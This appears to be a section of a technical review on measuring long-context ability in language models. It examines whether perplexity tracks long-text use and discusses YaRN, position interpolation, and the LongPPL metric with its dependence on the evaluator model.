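### YaRN and the cropped model

Differences between models can have other explanations, such as better training data. The cropping experiment by Gelberg and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing a single model with itself. With YaRN, at up to twice the training length, the model's perplexity stayed as flat as it did when the text was cropped to its most recent tokens, and the model retrieved no facts from outside that window.

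The retrieval result matters as much as the perplexity curve because a fix could use distant text and still have the same perplexity as the cropped model. It might improve predictions for a few tokens by using distant text but make many others slightly worse by changing the rotation angles, so that the two effects cancel. The retrieval result rules this out for YaRN in this test, but it does not show that YaRN never uses distant text, since other models with YaRN have found hidden facts at several times their training length.

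### Arithmetic past 4K

Perplexity on novels is a weak test of whether a model uses the whole text, because a model can often guess the next word from the sentence it is in. Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B in their test on long lists of arithmetic problems. Each problem adds, subtracts, multiplies or integer-divides two random numbers of one to five digits and gives the result. The model read each list once and predicted every token from the correct tokens before it. An answer counted as correct only if the model's top choice was right for every token. The table gives perplexity by position in the list, with and without position interpolation. The model had no further training in either case.

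| Llama 2 7B | First 2K | 2K–4K | 4K–8K | 8K–16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.09 | 2.05 | >100 | >100 |
| Interpolated to 8K | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Interpolated to 16K | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Position interpolation cut perplexity between 4K and 8K from more than 100 to 4.39. Exact accuracy nevertheless stayed low there.

A perplexity of 4.39 corresponds to a typical probability of 23 percent per token, or roughly 0.3 percent for a whole four-token answer. At the unmodified model's perplexity of 2.05, the same calculation gives about 6 percent. Because the model has to get every digit right, a moderate drop in the probability of each token becomes a large drop in the probability of the answer.

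At 16K, the answer tokens had a perplexity of about 16. This is a large improvement on more than 100, but it is worse than guessing, because spreading the probability evenly over the ten digits would give 10. The model must therefore have been giving high probabilities to wrong digits.

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that perplexity can overstate long-context ability. It does so mainly because the fix is compared with a collapsed model. A perplexity of 4.39 is more than double the 2.05 that the model reaches within its training length, which already shows that something is wrong.

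They also contrast these results with natural language, where they say interpolation keeps perplexity close to the original model's. They quote perplexities of about 7 for LLaMA 7B at 8K and 16K tokens, but these match the results after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, interpolation harms predictions in books as well, as Chen and colleagues' own figures showed, so the contrast between books and arithmetic is smaller than it looks.

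### The case for perplexity

*A Controlled Study* reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that, among extended versions of one base model, lower perplexity correlated strongly with higher scores on long-text tasks, at least for fine-tuned models that attend to the full text. The exceptions were some methods that approximate attention, for example by letting the model attend to only part of the text.

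The results for Llama 2 7B at 32K tokens support this. The six extended versions in the last section's table rank in the same order by perplexity and by RULER score, except that fine-tuned YaRN and fine-tuned position interpolation swap places. Those two have almost equal perplexities, but their RULER scores are 21 points apart.

The disagreement with Hu and colleagues largely disappears if we split a model's average loss into two parts, one that depends on how well the model predicts from nearby text and one that depends on what it gains from distant text. Models differ greatly in the first part. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexities from 3.72 to 5.48 for nine models on government reports, a spread of 0.39 in average loss. That is more than four times the 0.09 that the best model in *A Controlled Study*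 gained from an extra 28K tokens of context. The corpora differ, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that ranking unrelated models by perplexity mostly ranks their short-range predictions.

Versions of one model that share a tokeniser and fine-tuning data start with the same short-range ability, so differences in their perplexity are more likely to come from the extension method. Some of these differences are very large, as with NTK scaling without further training, and a model that predicts ordinary text so badly is unlikely to do well on any task.

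Methods that discard text are exceptions for the same reason. They predict almost as well from nearby text and lose only the smaller benefit of distant text. LM-Infinite's perplexity at 32K, for example, was only 7 percent above the recent-text baseline, although its retrieval was very poor.

Low perplexity is only weak evidence that a model uses the whole text, although high perplexity is good evidence that a fix has failed. The evidence from low perplexity is stronger if the model scores clearly better with the whole text than with only the recent part, measured on the same tokens.

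### Perplexity on the tokens that matter

Fang and colleagues tried to keep perplexity as a convenient measure while removing the tokens that hide the effect. They began with LongEval, a test in which the model has to return the number stored under a named line in a long list. Most of a correct reply, such as "the <REGISTER_CONTENT> in line tender-clause is", repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the list. For two models, they compared accuracy at different prompt lengths with perplexity on each part of the reply. Perplexity on the number closely followed accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply was almost unrelated to it.

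Ordinary documents don't mark the tokens that matter, so LongPPL, their measure, has to find them. It works in four steps:

1. A strong model, called the evaluator, computes the log-probability of each token given all the text before it.
2. The evaluator computes the log-probability again with only about the latest 4K tokens. The difference between the two results is the token's gain.
3. LongPPL keeps a token if its gain is greater than 2 and its log-probability with the full text is greater than −2.
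4. The model under test reads the full text, and LongPPL is its perplexity on the kept tokens alone.

A gain of 2 means that distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely. A log-probability of −2 corresponds to a probability of 13.5 percent. Suppose the evaluator gives three tokens the following probabilities:

| Token | Full text | Latest 4K only | Gain | Log-probability, full text | Kept? |
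|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.22 | −0.69 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.11 | No |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 | No |

Only token A counts as evidence of whether a model can use the distant text. Token B is easy to predict with or without that text. Token C becomes more likely with it but remains very unlikely, so it is probably weak evidence.

On LongEval, where the right answer is known, the gain alone separated the number's tokens from the rest of the reply with 85.6 percent accuracy, and adding the log-probability condition raised this to 98.2 percent. In government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a gain above 2, which fits the opening example.

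Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32K tokens and compared it with the models' scores on three benchmarks. A useful measure should have a correlation with those scores close to −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Every token weighted by its gain | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
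| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The metric in the second row weights each token by how many times more likely the distant text makes it, capped at 5, instead of keeping or dropping it. Easy tokens still have a weight of about 1, and there are so many that they probably dominate the average.

LongPPL clearly does better than ordinary perplexity, but the comparison is unfair to ordinary perplexity because the nine models use different tokenisers and the per-token figures were not converted to bits per byte. The five models based on Llama or Mistral, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 tokens, have perplexities between 3.72 and 4.54, while the Qwen, Phi and Yi models, which have larger vocabularies, have perplexities between 5.03 and 5.48. The different tokenisers therefore probably explain part of the missing correlation.

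Tokeniser differences don't fully explain why perplexity and LongPPL rank models differently. Among the five Llama and Mistral models, YaRN 7B has a better perplexity than Mistral 7B (4.20 against 4.33) but a much worse LongPPL (3.67 against 2.68).

### How much the evaluator matters

LongPPL needs an evaluator model that can itself use distant text. Fang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters and a context of 128K tokens. They repeated the calculation with Mistral Large 2 and with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and report strong correlations with benchmark scores in both cases. Individual results changed more with the choice of evaluator than those correlations suggest.

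| Model | Perplexity | LongPPL, Qwen2-72B | LongPPL, Mistral Large 2 | LongPPL, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.72 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 1.76 |
| FILM 7B | 4.54 | 2.51 | 2.95 | 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.33 | 2.68 | 3.35 | 2.19 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 5.30 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.03 | 2.96 | 2.73 | 2.36 |
| Phi-3-small | 5.48 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 2.46 |
| CLEX 7B | 3.93 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 2.89 |
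| Yi 6B | 5.17 | 3.66 | 3.76 | 2.93 |
| YaRN 7B | 4.20 | 3.67 | 4.82 | 3.09 |

All three evaluators rank Mixtral first and the same three models last, but the order in between depends on the evaluator. FILM 7B ranks second when Qwen2-72B is the evaluator and fifth when Mistral Large 2 is, and Mistral 7B drops from third to sixth. A LongPPL figure therefore means little without the name of the evaluator, and small differences between models are unreliable.

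A model can't serve as its own evaluator. When each of the nine models chose its own tokens, the LongPPL scores all fell between 1.64 and 1.92, and the ranking was no longer meaningful. This is partly because the selection is circular. A model that selects only tokens to which it gives a probability above 13.5 percent can never have a LongPPL above 7.39, however poorly it uses distant text, and a weak model picks different tokens from a strong one. The probability threshold is still necessary with a separate evaluator, because without it LongPPL had hardly any correlation with the benchmark.

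The choice of evaluator also limits what LongPPL can measure, because the metric counts only the tokens that the evaluator could predict from distant text. If a model draws a connection that the evaluator misses, its score does not improve. Many of the selected tokens are probably names, numbers and terms that appeared earlier in the document, like the copied words in PG-19. If so, LongPPL is closer to a retrieval test on natural text than to a test of understanding a whole argument or plot.

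A training experiment gives some evidence that these tokens matter beyond the correlation. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32K-token book sequences with a loss that weights high-gain tokens up to five times as heavily as ordinary ones. After 200 steps with a raised RoPE base and rescaled attention, the model scored 49.7 on RULER, against 42.7 with the ordinary loss. Its accuracy on LongEval rose from 24 to 46 percent, but its LongBench score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. With position interpolation instead, the RULER improvement was only 0.7 points. Emphasising these tokens seems to help a model look things up, but to help much less on the more realistic tasks in LongBench.

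### Loss and LongPPL in 26 matched models

The nine models differ in size, data and training, so any of these could contribute to the correlation. Bertsch and colleagues provide a stricter test with OlmPool, their set of 26 matched models. They tested how well each of several measures that take less compute predicts HELMET scores at 32K, using R² (the share of variation explained, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit).

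| Measure | R² with HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of long-text training | 0.06 |
| Average of 16 short-text benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| HELMET at 8K, before extension | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, before extension | 0.39 |

Wikipedia text gave the best result of the 11 held-out samples. Academic writing and code gave values between 0.01 and 0.20, though one might expect them to depend more on distant text.

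Most of these measures come from models that had not yet trained on long text, so their failure is weak evidence about perplexity on long documents. The loss at the end of long-text training is more relevant because it was measured on 64K-token sequences, but it was the worst predictor. Sharing a tokeniser and data was evidently not enough to make it informative. The models in *A Controlled Study* also began with identical weights, while those in OlmPool differ in architecture and often in their random starting weights, and both can change their short-range predictions.

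Bertsch and colleagues also calculated LongPPL for every model and report that LongPPL, RULER and HELMET correlate closely. In their published scores, the correlation between LongPPL and HELMET at 32K is about −0.81 (R² of about 0.65). That is much stronger than for any measure in the table, but weaker than the −0.97 that Fang and colleagues found with LongBench.

Much of the correlation between LongPPL and HELMET scores comes from whether a model uses sliding windows. All 15 models with sliding windows have a LongPPL of at least 4.23, while the 11 models without them score at most 3.85. Within the two groups, the correlation is weaker, at about −0.78 and −0.62. One model with sliding windows has the third-best HELMET score, 53.7, but its LongPPL of 4.28 is worse than that of a model without them whose HELMET score is 42.9. LongPPL is therefore good at detecting restricted access to distant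 text, but it can be a poor guide to how much the restriction affects a particular task.

All 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues scored had already trained on long text, so how well LongPPL ranks training-free fixes is still largely untested. One test would be to have an evaluator model trained on long text choose the tokens once, then score a single frozen model on those tokens with each fix, and again with only the most recent text as input.
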